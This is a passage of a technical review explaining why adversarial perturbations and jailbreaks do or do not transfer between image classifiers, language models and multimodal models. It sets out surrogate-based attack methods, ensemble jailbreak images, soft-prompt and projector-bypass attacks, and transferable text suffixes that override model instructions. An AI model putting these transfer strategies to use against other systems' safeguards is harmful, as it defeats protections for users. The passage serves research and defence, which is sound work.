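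A later experiment tested the assumption of linearity more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and act as a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its perturbed version usually lie in different regions, and that a path in the gradient-sign direction crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. That may be too strong, because a network's slope can stay nearly constant along a path that crosses many regions. But researchers still need to check how well linearity holds for a given model and perturbation budget.

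### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

If a perturbation has to point only partly along the gradient, each image should have many directions in which an attack succeeds. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted mutually perpendicular directions of this kind. If a perturbation must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to fool a model, there can be at most 1/α² such directions, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. A required cosine of 0.2 allows up to 25 directions, and 0.15 allows up to 44.

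In tests on two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of 44 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the victim 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, an average of about 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only about two of those also fooled the victim.

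The attack allowed large perturbations, with a length of up to 5 in an image of 784 pixels, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 18% of the brightness scale. But random noise of that size doesn't usually change a classifier's answer, so the surrogate's directions must reflect something that the two models have in common.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance from an image to a model's decision boundary, where the model changes the image's label. In the direction of an adversarial perturbation, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and an ordinary victim's boundary differed from it by 0.32. For a victim trained to resist perturbations, the difference was 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 goes well beyond both boundaries, so it still fooled the defended model. The boundaries were also close to each other in random directions and in the direction of real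 images from another class. The attack therefore exploits a general similarity between the models.

Measuring the distance between boundaries doesn't explain why they are close, but one experiment in the same paper suggests that part of the reason is in the data. The researchers averaged all images of the digit 3 and all images of the digit 7, then shifted each test image along the difference between the two averages. They computed this shift without a model, yet it reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39% and that of a simple neural network from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

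Tramèr and colleagues then built a case in which transfer fails. They started with a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate at telling 3s from 7s, and over 60% of perturbations transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the product of their values was negative in every 3 and positive in every 7. The linear model can't use a product of pixels, so it kept relying on the strokes, while the quadratic model learned to rely on the two pixels. Each model was still easy to attack, but perturbations no longer transferred between them.

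Two accurate and fragile models that rely on different patterns can therefore resist each other's perturbations, even when they receive the same images. The altered digits are artificial, but the result is worth taking seriously for multimodal models because different developers train them on different data and for different purposes.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models share weaknesses because they learn the same real patterns from the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation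 to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its agreement with the label by changing the images slightly.

Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in ordinary photographs. It went as follows.

1. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a different class as the target. For a dog, the target might be "cat".
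3. They perturbed the photograph slightly until the classifier labelled it "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
4. They changed the photograph's label to "cat" as well, so that to a person the whole collection appeared to have wrong labels.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, unperturbed ones with their correct labels.

When the researchers had chosen the target classes at random, the new classifier still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Guessing would give about 10%, and a classifier trained on the original photographs reached 95.3%. The new classifier had therefore learned something useful about real objects from the perturbations, which would not have happened if they were meaningless noise.

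Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh which found that faint traces of the target class's visible features in the perturbations could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this problem by assigning the targets by a fixed rule, so that every dog is labelled "cat", for example. A classifier that learned from visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. Its accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real photographs.

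If fragile cat patterns are present in the data, separate models will probably learn some of the same ones, and a perturbation that adds those shared patterns will transfer between the models. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used one network, ResNet-50, to make a relabelled collection, then trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the collection were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. The account requires this correlation, but the evidence comes from only five architectures, which could differ in both respects for some other reason.

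The relabelling experiment is causal evidence because the researchers controlled which patterns went with which labels. It establishes that non-robust features exist and that models can learn from them, but not that every perturbation uses them. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and from which a new classifier could not learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes perturbations of this kind to adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. If this account is right, perturbations that use features of the data should transfer widely, and those that exploit bugs should mostly work on only one model.

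Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. They could be textures that mean nothing to a person, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, attacks might transfer better from a surrogate that uses these parts the way a person does. Consistent with this, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that surrogates trained to be slightly robust produced perturbations that changed the victim's internal features more broadly than those from ordinary or very robust surrogates. Such perturbations depend less on a few fragile features that the victim may lack.

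Even if models share non-robust features, the relabelling experiment does not explain why different models learn the same ones. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

### One perturbation, two different mistakes

A perturbation that makes the surrogate model classify an image as a cat can make the victim model classify it as a frog. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) call this a "different mistake", as opposed to a "same mistake", where both models predict the same wrong class. They found that same mistakes were more common, but that different mistakes occurred even between similar models and at every perturbation size they tested.

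Models often agree on the same wrong answer, which supports the account based on non-robust features. If a perturbation adds patterns found in real cat images, a victim model that has learned those patterns should also answer "cat". If the perturbation only damaged the image, models would still make errors, but they would agree less on which wrong answer to give.

Waseda et al. argue that two models make different mistakes on the same adversarial image when they use the same non-robust features differently. Suppose a perturbation of a dog photograph adds one pattern typical of cats and another typical of frogs. If the surrogate gives the cat pattern a weight of 3 and the frog pattern a weight of 1, it will classify the image as a cat. If the victim's weights are 1 and 2, it will classify the image as a frog, even though it also detects the cat pattern.

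This mechanism is reasonable, but it makes the account less precise. Agreement between two models now counts as evidence that they use shared features in the same way, and disagreement as evidence that they use them differently. The account cannot predict which will occur unless a researcher can measure the weights before running the attack. Waseda et al. extend the account of Ilyas and colleagues to more cases, but also show that two models with the same fragile features need not make the same error.

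### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much damage a transferred perturbation should do. Let gₛ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at a given image and gᵥ the gradient of the victim's loss at the same image. A small perturbation δ changes the victim's loss by about δ·gᵥ. The attacker does not know gᵥ, so the best available choice is to move a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient:

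δ = ε gₛ / ‖gₛ‖,

where ‖gₛ‖ is the length, or norm, of the gradient. Putting this δ into the first expression gives the rise in the victim's loss:

δ·gᵥ = ε (gₛ·gᵥ) / ‖gₛ‖ = ε ‖gᵥ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with direct access to the victim would move along gᵥ itself. The cosine would then be 1 and the rise ε‖gᵥ‖. The cosine, which researchers call gradient alignment, is thus the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

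If ε = 1, the victim's gradient has norm 4 and the cosine is 0.15, the transferred perturbation raises the victim's loss by 1 × 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. A direct attack would raise it by 4. The transferred attack succeeds if a rise of 0.5 is enough to change the victim's answer, but fails if a rise of 1 is needed. The attacker could match the direct attack with a perturbation about 6.7 times as large, provided that the victim's loss stays nearly linear over that distance.

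A cosine of 0.15 is larger than it looks, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In an image with 150,528 values, the cosine between random directions is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. Even a cosine of 0.1 is nearly 40 times that. Random directions are a somewhat lenient baseline, though, because image models may share simple tendencies, such as responding most to the centre of a picture, that align their gradients even if they recognise objects in different ways. A stricter baseline would be the cosine between one model's gradient at one image and the other model's gradient at an unrelated image.

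The formula also explains why attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the norm is that of the victim's gradient. If one model's gradient has a norm of 4 and the other's a norm of 1, attacks transferred to the first will raise its loss four times as much as attacks transferred to the second. Transfer between real models is often uneven. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers of ordinary photographs and found that perturbations transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but poorly in the other direction. Training a model to resist perturbations can also make transfer uneven. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network in this way, perturbations computed on an undefended network caused it to make errors on 19.6% of digits, while perturbations computed on the defended network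 caused the undefended one to make errors on 40.9%.

Demontis and colleagues added a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample used to train it. If retraining the surrogate on a different sample of the same data greatly changes the loss at a given point, the attack may depend on chance features of the original sample. A simpler surrogate with stronger regularization, which discourages large weights, usually has a smoother and more stable loss.

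The researchers tested these factors with several kinds of classifier on two tasks, distinguishing handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting malicious Android applications. They trained each surrogate on different data from its victim and built a simple and a complex version of most kinds of classifier. Simple surrogates produced more transferable perturbations on average, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. When the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the victim's, the victim's error under the transferred attack was higher relative to its error under a direct attack.

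Even in these small experiments, the formula had limits. Gradient norms are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. The complex version of one linear method had the largest gradients of all the digit classifiers, but it was not the most vulnerable. The formula also can't describe victims without gradients, such as random forests, which classify digits through a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Perturbations still transferred well to these forests. In one tree, the attack changed a pixel with a threshold of 0.002 from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to reverse the tree's answer. In the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more resistant.

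There is better evidence that gradient alignment accompanies transfer than that it predicts transfer. Researchers measure alignment as the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, so they can't calculate it for a closed commercial model whose gradients they can't access. For open models they can calculate it quickly without running an attack, but the result doesn't explain why the gradients align. One possible explanation is that the models share non-robust features, since models that respond to the same patterns tend to have similar gradients.

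*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) links transfer to the interaction between perturbed pixels, which is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If two changes each raise the surrogate's loss by 1 but together raise it by 5, their interaction is 3. Perturbations with less interaction transferred better, and penalizing interaction during the attack improved transfer. A plausible reason is that an effect that requires a specific combination of pixels is more likely to depend on one model's weights. But interaction depends only on the perturbation and the surrogate, so it cannot explain why the same perturbation fools one victim model and not another.

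### From a class label to open-ended text

A classifier has a fixed list of answers, so a researcher can compare two models' gradients for the same label. A model that writes text has no such list, and its loss, and therefore its gradient, depends on the question and on the exact answer the attacker chooses. For the same photograph, two models might have well-aligned gradients for the description "a motorcycle" and nearly perpendicular ones for a compliant answer to a harmful request. A single alignment score for a pair of multimodal models would not show this difference.

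The distinction between same and different mistakes also becomes less clear. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, some answers, such as sheep in a truck, combined content from the target photograph and the source. Researchers could still apply the distinction to individual elements of an answer, such as its main object and its setting.

### The same encoder with different gradients

Classifier research mostly treated each model as a single unit trained for one task. In an adapter-style model, the loss reaches the pixels through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder. If h is the gradient of the loss at the encoder's output, the gradient at the pixels is

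g = Jᵀh,

where J is the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes with each pixel. Two models with the same encoder have the same J at a given image, but they can have different values of h, because different projectors and language models process the output.

A surrogate and a victim can have identical encoders and still have pixel gradients with a cosine of 0. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, one that depends only on the left half of the picture and one that depends only on the right half. If the surrogate's answer depends only on the left number and the victim's only on the right, their gradients do not overlap. This is one possible reason why the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues, which depended on the surrogate's language model as well as its encoder, failed even between models with a common encoder.

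Captioning attacks that use only an encoder avoid this problem because the attacker does not need the surrogate's h. But the attacker usually wants a large change in the encoder's output, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to such a change. The first-order formula is most reliable for small perturbations, whereas many commercial models were tested with a budget of 16/255.

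### Different training objectives

The largest doubt about applying the classifier results to multimodal models is whether they hold for models trained on other tasks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work on non-robust features with models trained in four ways: to predict class labels, to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden parts of an image, and to remove noise from an image.

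The researchers extracted non-robust features from a classifier trained on labels, then trained encoders of each kind on images that contained only these features. To measure usefulness, they placed a simple classifier on top of each encoder and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached after training on natural images. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.433 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones. For the least successful kind of training, the ratio with non-robust features was 0.307. Features that helped one kind of model were therefore much less useful to others.

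Perturbations followed the same pattern, transferring well between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between a label-trained model and a contrastive model with the same architecture. In these tests the training objective mattered more than the architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts suited to one kind of training. They also found that robust features did not produce reliably robust models under stronger attacks, so they doubt that adversarial weakness comes from the data alone.

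The experiments used image-only encoders and small pictures, so they are indirect evidence about CLIP. CLIP's training is also contrastive, but it matches images with texts, and a model may learn many of the same patterns from captions as from class labels. If the result extends to CLIP, perturbations should transfer easily between encoders trained to match images with texts and less easily from them to encoders trained in other ways.

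Nie and colleagues succeeded using only CLIP surrogates, which is compatible with this but does not confirm it. Most of the commercial victims may have contained encoders trained on similar objectives, or CLIP's fragile patterns may be useful under other objectives too. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing open models that have the same training images and architecture but different objectives.

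### Why jailbreaks may be different

The account based on non-robust features also suggests why attacks that cause wrong descriptions transfer and jailbreaks mostly do not. Any large collection of captioned photographs contains patterns that help identify motorcycles, so encoders trained on different collections can learn the same fragile patterns. Ordinary photographs contain no comparable pattern that indicates whether a model should comply with a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse such requests at a later stage, and this training differs from company to company. An image that stops a model from refusing may have to exploit details of that model's weights, which would make it closer to an adversarial bug.

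This is an inference from the classifier work, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Jailbreak images transferred partially between models that began training with identical weights. Bugs in those weights could explain this if further training left them in place, but the models also shared most of their training data, which could explain it too.

Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment for captions. They would perturb photographs of bicycles until a CLIP-type model matched them with captions about motorcycles, train a new model on these mismatched pairs, and test it on ordinary photographs and captions. If the new model did well, that would show that the perturbations contain patterns useful for matching images with text. Training the new model under a different objective would show how widely those patterns are useful. The experiment has no obvious version for jailbreaks, because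 the last step needs ordinary images with correct answers, and no ordinary photograph has "comply with the harmful request" as its correct answer.

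## Does it matter whether an attack changes the input or the internal representation?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that jailbreak images don't transfer because of where the attack enters the model. An input-space attack changes data that every model receives in the same form, such as text, while a representation-space attack changes the internal activations of one model. The paper hypothesizes that input-space attacks can transfer, but representation-space attacks cannot unless the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way. Another possible explanation is that ordinary photographs contain no pattern that means "comply with this request".

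The distinction concerns where the attacker applies the change, not which part of the surrogate they use to compute it. Inkawhich and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations from the hidden layers of image classifiers and beat competition-winning methods by over 30% on measures of targeted attack. Despite the title, these were input-space attacks in Gupta and colleagues' sense, because the victim models received altered photographs.

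### Two networks that compute the same function

The theory starts with a simple network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and then multiplies these by a vector of weights w:

f(x) = w·φ(x).

A second network computes the same function with a different representation. An invertible matrix Q transforms the representation, and the weights change to compensate. The second network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), its weights are Qᵀw, and its output is

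(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

Because the outputs are equal for every input, they are also equal for every perturbed input. An input-space attack therefore does exactly the same damage to both networks. In a representation-space attack, the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation. This changes the first network's output by w·δ, but it changes the second network's output by

(Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ).

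Suppose the first network represents a photograph of a bicycle with two numbers, 3 for pedals and 1 for brightness. Its weights are 2 and 0, so its score for "bicycle" is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as 1 and 3, with weights 0 and 2, so its score is also 6. If an attacker subtracts 1 from the first number in each network, the first score falls to 4, but the second stays at 6 because its first number is brightness, which has a weight of 0. Changing the photograph so that the pedal number falls by 1 in both networks would reduce both scores to 4.

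In the two-network model, input-space attacks transfer perfectly because both networks compute the same function by assumption. Models from different companies do not compute the same function, and they may disagree most on perturbed images. Input-space perturbations did not transfer in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with altered digits, so there is no simple rule that input-space attacks transfer. The two-network model shows that the point of attack can matter, but it does not explain why input-space attacks transfer between real models.

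### How much of the effect survives

To estimate how badly a representation-space attack transfers, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection, with every orientation equally likely. If δ can have a length of at most ε, the most efficient attack on the first network points along its weights:

δ = εw / ‖w‖.

This changes the first output by ε‖w‖ and the second by ε w·(Qw)/‖w‖. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio,

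R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A ratio of 1 means that the attack keeps its whole effect, and 0 means that it has none. A negative ratio means that it pushes the second network's output the wrong way for the attacker, which happens half the time.

The ratio behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so on average each square is 1/H, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√H. More precisely, the mean absolute ratio is approximately √(2/(πH)). The probability of a ratio of at least t in either direction is no more than

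2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

The table applies these formulas to the three representation sizes among the language models that Gupta and colleagues later attacked.

| Dimensions, H | Mean absolute ratio | Upper bound on the probability of an absolute ratio of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.018 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 3 in 1 billion |
| 5,120 | 0.011 | 2 in 100 billion |

With 4,096 dimensions, an attack on average keeps about 1.2% of its effect. A ratio of 0.1 is very unlikely.

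The preprint states in two places that the magnitude of the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but by its own mathematics, only the probability of a large effect falls that fast. The mean magnitude falls as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. Between 2,048 and 5,120 dimensions, the mean drops by a little more than a third, while the bound on the probability of a large effect drops by a factor of several million.

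The preprint also states that an attack does equal harm to both networks only if Q leaves w unchanged. That condition is necessary for every δ to do equal harm, but a particular δ does equal harm whenever w·(Qδ) equals w·δ. In the bicycle example, an attacker who subtracts 1 from both numbers reduces both scores from 6 to 4, even though the networks have different weights. When Q is a rotation, the most efficient attack does equal harm only if Q leaves w unchanged, because R can be 1 only if Qw equals w.

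An attacker can thus make one δ work on several networks by accepting a weaker effect on each. With eight randomly rotated networks, the best single δ has about 1/√8, or 35%, of the full effect on each of them, but almost no effect on a ninth. This resembles the result of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose images jailbroke all eight models in a group and no model outside it.

### Classifiers and language models

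The first experiment used ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used for training. Each labelled about 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Perturbations of the photographs fooled the other classifiers about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Perturbations of hidden layers fooled the attacked classifiers but had little or no effect on the others. A few perturbations of the first layer transferred partially, possibly because the classifiers' representations were still similar at that depth.

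A larger perturbation budget strengthened the attack on the surrogate but did not improve transfer. Computing one perturbation on as many as seven classifiers did not improve transfer either. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 under the maximum norm. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget was about 64/255, four times the usual budget in the captioning attacks on commercial models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether small input-space perturbations would have transferred equally well.

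The failure in hidden layers is unsurprising because nothing in training determines where a classifier stores each feature. The unit that responds to fur in one network may respond to sky in another. A more demanding test would estimate the transformation between two classifiers and use it to translate the perturbation. In the two-network model, adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network restores the full effect, because w·(QQ⁻¹δ) = w·δ. If translated perturbations worked on real classifiers, that would be strong evidence that misalignment had blocked the original ones.

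Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts to attack eight independently developed language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Soft prompts are vectors inserted before a user's words in place of the vectors that real words would produce. Soft prompts computed on one model mostly did not increase harmful answers from other models with vectors of the same length. The researchers compare this with an earlier attack that added text to the request. That text was computed on an open model and increased their measure of harmful and helpful answers by around 24% on several commercial models. The two experiments used different models, so the contrast supports the hypothesis but does not isolate the cause.

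The soft prompts were also unstable. Repeating an attack with a different random start could greatly change its success on the surrogate itself. The prompts failed on other models whether they had worked well or badly on the surrogate, so weak attacks probably do not explain every failure. The researchers still acknowledge that the instability limits their conclusions about language models.

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved it at several points, which gave them 13 versions. Attacks transferred consistently among the pairs they tested, and many worked as well on the victim as on the surrogate.

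The 13 versions had similar representations, as the hypothesis requires, but they also had similar weights and probably gave similar answers. To separate these factors, an engineer could reorder the internal units of one version and rearrange its weights to match. The model would answer ordinary text exactly as before, but a soft prompt from another version would reach the wrong units. If the soft prompt stopped working, the cause would be the arrangement of the representation.

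### Text attacks on multimodal models

The hypothesis predicts that text jailbreaks will transfer between the kind of models where image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 16 adapter-style models from the Prismatic collection. They computed a short piece of text using two models at a time, added it to harmful requests and tried it on the other 14. The same text succeeded every time on some of those models and never on others.

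Transfer was somewhat stronger to victims with the same language model as the surrogates. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, as expected, because the victims received no images. The experiment in effect tested the language models after multimodal training. Many of the victims shared a language model with the surrogates and differed in parts that the attack did not involve.

Some of the successful texts led to harmful and useful answers that did not resemble the attack's target answers. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the texts overrode instructions in general, instead of only forcing an agreeable first word. Such an attack would be more likely to transfer, because its success would not depend on an exact sequence of words.

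The range from 0% to 100% also means that changing the input is not enough to make an attack transfer. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) found that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher, although both are text inputs. They conclude that even text jailbreaks transfer because models represent requests in similar ways, and that ciphers rely on quirks of individual models. If so, similarity of representations matters both for attacks on the input and for attacks on the internal representation, and the boundary between the two is less sharp than Gupta and colleagues' hypothesis suggests.

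### Two measures of similar representations

To measure how closely two models' representations match, Gupta and colleagues used average cosine similarity and centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Both start from the vectors that two models produce for the same n inputs. If aᵢ is the first model's vector for input i and bᵢ is the second model's, the average cosine similarity is

(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ·bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖).

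This score is close to 1 when each input's two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and 0 when they are perpendicular on average. It requires the vectors to have the same number of dimensions, and it depends on the coordinates each model uses. Rotating all of one model's vectors can lower the score to 0 even though they contain the same information.

CKA compares relationships between inputs. For each model, the researcher first subtracts the average vector from all the others, which is the centring in the name. The next step is to compute the dot product of every pair of the model's vectors. These products form a table, K for the first model and L for the second, and the score is

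CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) × Tr(LL)),

where Tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. If both models treat the same pairs of images as alike, their tables resemble each other and the score is close to 1. A rotation doesn't change the dot product of two vectors, so it doesn't change the tables or the score.

CKA can't detect the failure that the two-network model predicts, because two networks that differ only by a rotation always have a CKA of 1. Yet a representation-space attack in 4,096 dimensions keeps on average only about 1.2% of its effect when transferred between them. Measurements on language models fit this. Pairs of the 13 related Llama versions had cosine similarities above 0.9 and CKA above 0.99, and soft prompts transferred between them. Pairs of independent models had cosine similarities below 0.05, and soft prompts mostly failed to transfer, although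 CKA ranged from around 0.4 to 0.99.

The highest CKA scores between independent models may be misleading for another reason. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print for CKA has no centring step. Suppose that two models represent four pictures with two numbers each:

| Picture | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| 2 | (10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| 3 | (10, −1) | (1, 10) |
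| 4 | (10, −1) | (−1, 10) |

The first model separates pictures 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, while the second separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. These groupings are unrelated, and with centring the models' CKA is 0. Without centring, the constant 10 dominates every dot product and CKA is 0.9999, even though the average cosine similarity is 0. If the researchers computed CKA as printed, a score of 0.99 with a cosine below 0.05 could mean either that two models share a structure under different rotations or that each adds a large constant to its vectors.

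Average cosine similarity has a related weakness, because a large shared component can push it above 0.9 even if the two models differ in the few directions that affect refusal. The researchers call both measures heuristic and do not claim that either is enough to determine whether an attack will transfer.

### Attacks applied after the projector

Gupta and colleagues compared the Prismatic models' vectors for 100 photographs at several stages. Directly after the projector, no two models had similar vectors by cosine similarity, though some groups of models had high CKA. In the last layer of the language model, models that shared a language model again had highly similar vectors. The projectors therefore seem to place the same photograph in different parts of the language model's input space, and the language models then make its representations similar again.

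The researchers then bypassed the projector by computing jailbreaks directly on the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks transferred. They infer that differences between projectors stop image jailbreaks from transferring, while the language models are similar enough for attacks to transfer. This inference also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a separate first stage of projector training blocked transfer.

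The representation-space attacks transferred even though the measured similarity after the projector was low, which can seem to contradict the theory. The preprint's abstract attributes the transfer to alignment at that same point. One possible explanation is that the similarity measurements reflect where each model places ordinary photographs, while an attack that supplies a vector directly depends only on how the model responds to that vector. Two language models that began with the same weights may respond alike to the same vector even if their projectors never produce the same vector for the same photograph.

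Bypassing the projector also gives the attacker more freedom. In a model with the dimensions of LLaVA-1.5, a photograph has 338,688 colour values, but the projector's output has 2,949,120 numbers. Almost all combinations of those numbers match no photograph. So the attacks may have transferred because they could use vectors that no image can produce, not only because they avoided the differences between projectors. To test this, a researcher could take the projected vectors of an ordinary jailbreak image, which an image can produce, and insert them directly into the victim. If the victim complied but refused when it received the image itself, the projector would be the obstacle.

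### Do images act like changes to a representation?

Every model attacked with an image receives the same pixels, so the attack is an input-space attack by the original definition. Gupta and colleagues classify it differently because they treat the language model as the target. Its normal data is text, and an image reaches it only as vectors from the projector. They compare this to a brain implant that acts on neurons and bypasses the senses.

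The comparison leaves out the step in which each victim's own encoder and projector convert the altered pixels. In the two-network model, the attacker adds the same δ to both representations, but in an image attack each language model receives a different change. The attack can still transfer despite this difference. Suppose an engineer copies a multimodal model, shuffles the order of the numbers in its projected vectors, and rearranges the language model's weights to match. The copy gives the same answer as the original to every image and question, so every image that jailbreaks the original also jailbreaks the copy, even though the cosine similarity between the two sets of projected vectors may be close to 0.

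The proposed explanation for why image jailbreaks fail to transfer holds only if the victim's language model does not compensate for its different projector. The language model evidently does compensate on ordinary photographs, because both models describe them correctly. But developers train the projector and language model to work together on such photographs, not on the unusual vectors that a jailbreak image produces. The explanation is plausible for those vectors, but the similarity measurements on ordinary photographs do not test it.

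Captioning attacks such as that of Nie and colleagues are the strongest evidence against a general rule that image perturbations don't transfer. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports effective image attacks on commercial models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues) reports a single perturbation that deceived various CLIP encoders and multimodal models built on them, across different images and tasks. These attacks should not have succeeded so widely if image perturbations always acted like arbitrary changes to one model's representation.

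A narrower version of the account can accommodate them. Suppose that a captioning attack makes the vision encoder's output for a bicycle photograph resemble its output for a harbour. One model's projector represents a harbour as (5, 0) and another's as (0, 5). These vectors are perpendicular, but each language model has learned to associate its own projector's vector with a harbour, so both captions describe a harbour. A jailbreak image may instead depend on a direction in the encoder's output that does not correspond to anything in ordinary photographs, and each projector may convert that direction differently. If so, transfer depends on whether the victim model has learned to interpret the change, and it matters much less whether the attack changes the input or the internal representation.

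This interpretation fits the non-robust features account, but it is an inference. Testing it would require a way to measure in advance which directions two projectors convert consistently.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some image attacks on multimodal models transfer, and they identify several ways these differ from the jailbreaks that failed. Some of the successful attacks changed the meaningful content of the image. Others provoked toxic text without making the model follow a harmful request, or aimed at one particular output instead of working for every request. They say it is unclear which difference matters most. The perturbation that Huang and colleagues found makes it less likely that universality alone prevents transfer. However, that perturbation had to work on many images, while the jailbreak images had to work with many requests.

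Research on speech recognition suggests another possible cause of limited transfer. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah et al., 2022) identified six factors that affect targeted transfer between speech recognisers, including the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the sequence. Transfer was limited even though the attacks changed the input recordings. These factors may explain part of the difference between jailbreaks and attacks on classifiers, because jailbreaks also involve long outputs and large vocabularies. They cannot explain why text jailbreaks transferred between Prismatic models while image jailbreaks did not, because both needed similar answers from similar models.

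### Changes in the 2026 version

Gupta and colleagues later revised the work as *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*. The organisers of *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, selected it for a short talk. The workshop's papers are non-archival, so this was not a main-conference publication.

The new abstract refers to classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. It also gives a more precise reason for treating images as representation perturbations. It says that text enters different models through a shared, discrete tokenizer, whereas each model's projector maps images in its own way, so the same perturbation produces perpendicular vectors in different models. This contrast is too sharp as a general statement, because language models from different families often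 split text into different tokens, and each has its own table for turning tokens into vectors. The models do share the written text, just as they share the pixels of an image.

The 2026 abstract also makes stronger claims about cause. In 2025, the researchers called alignment a sufficient condition for representation-space attacks to transfer, but allowed that there could be others. The 2026 abstract calls it "the deciding mechanism" and reports that aligning the representations restores transfer for both image jailbreaks and attacks on language models. It also suggests that misaligned interfaces could serve as a natural defence. Restored transfer would be good causal evidence if the researchers had aligned two previously unrelated models and changed nothing else. It would be weaker evidence if they had compared models that were already closely related, as with the 13 Llama versions.

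The 2025 preprint's experiments on multimodal models covered only the adapter-style design, in which a projector connects a separate vision encoder to a language model. Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between versions of Chameleon, which has no such projector. The preprint's researchers suggest that this happened because the versions represent images differently, but they did not measure the representations. Comparing how the versions represent images would show whether differences in representation can block transfer without a projector.

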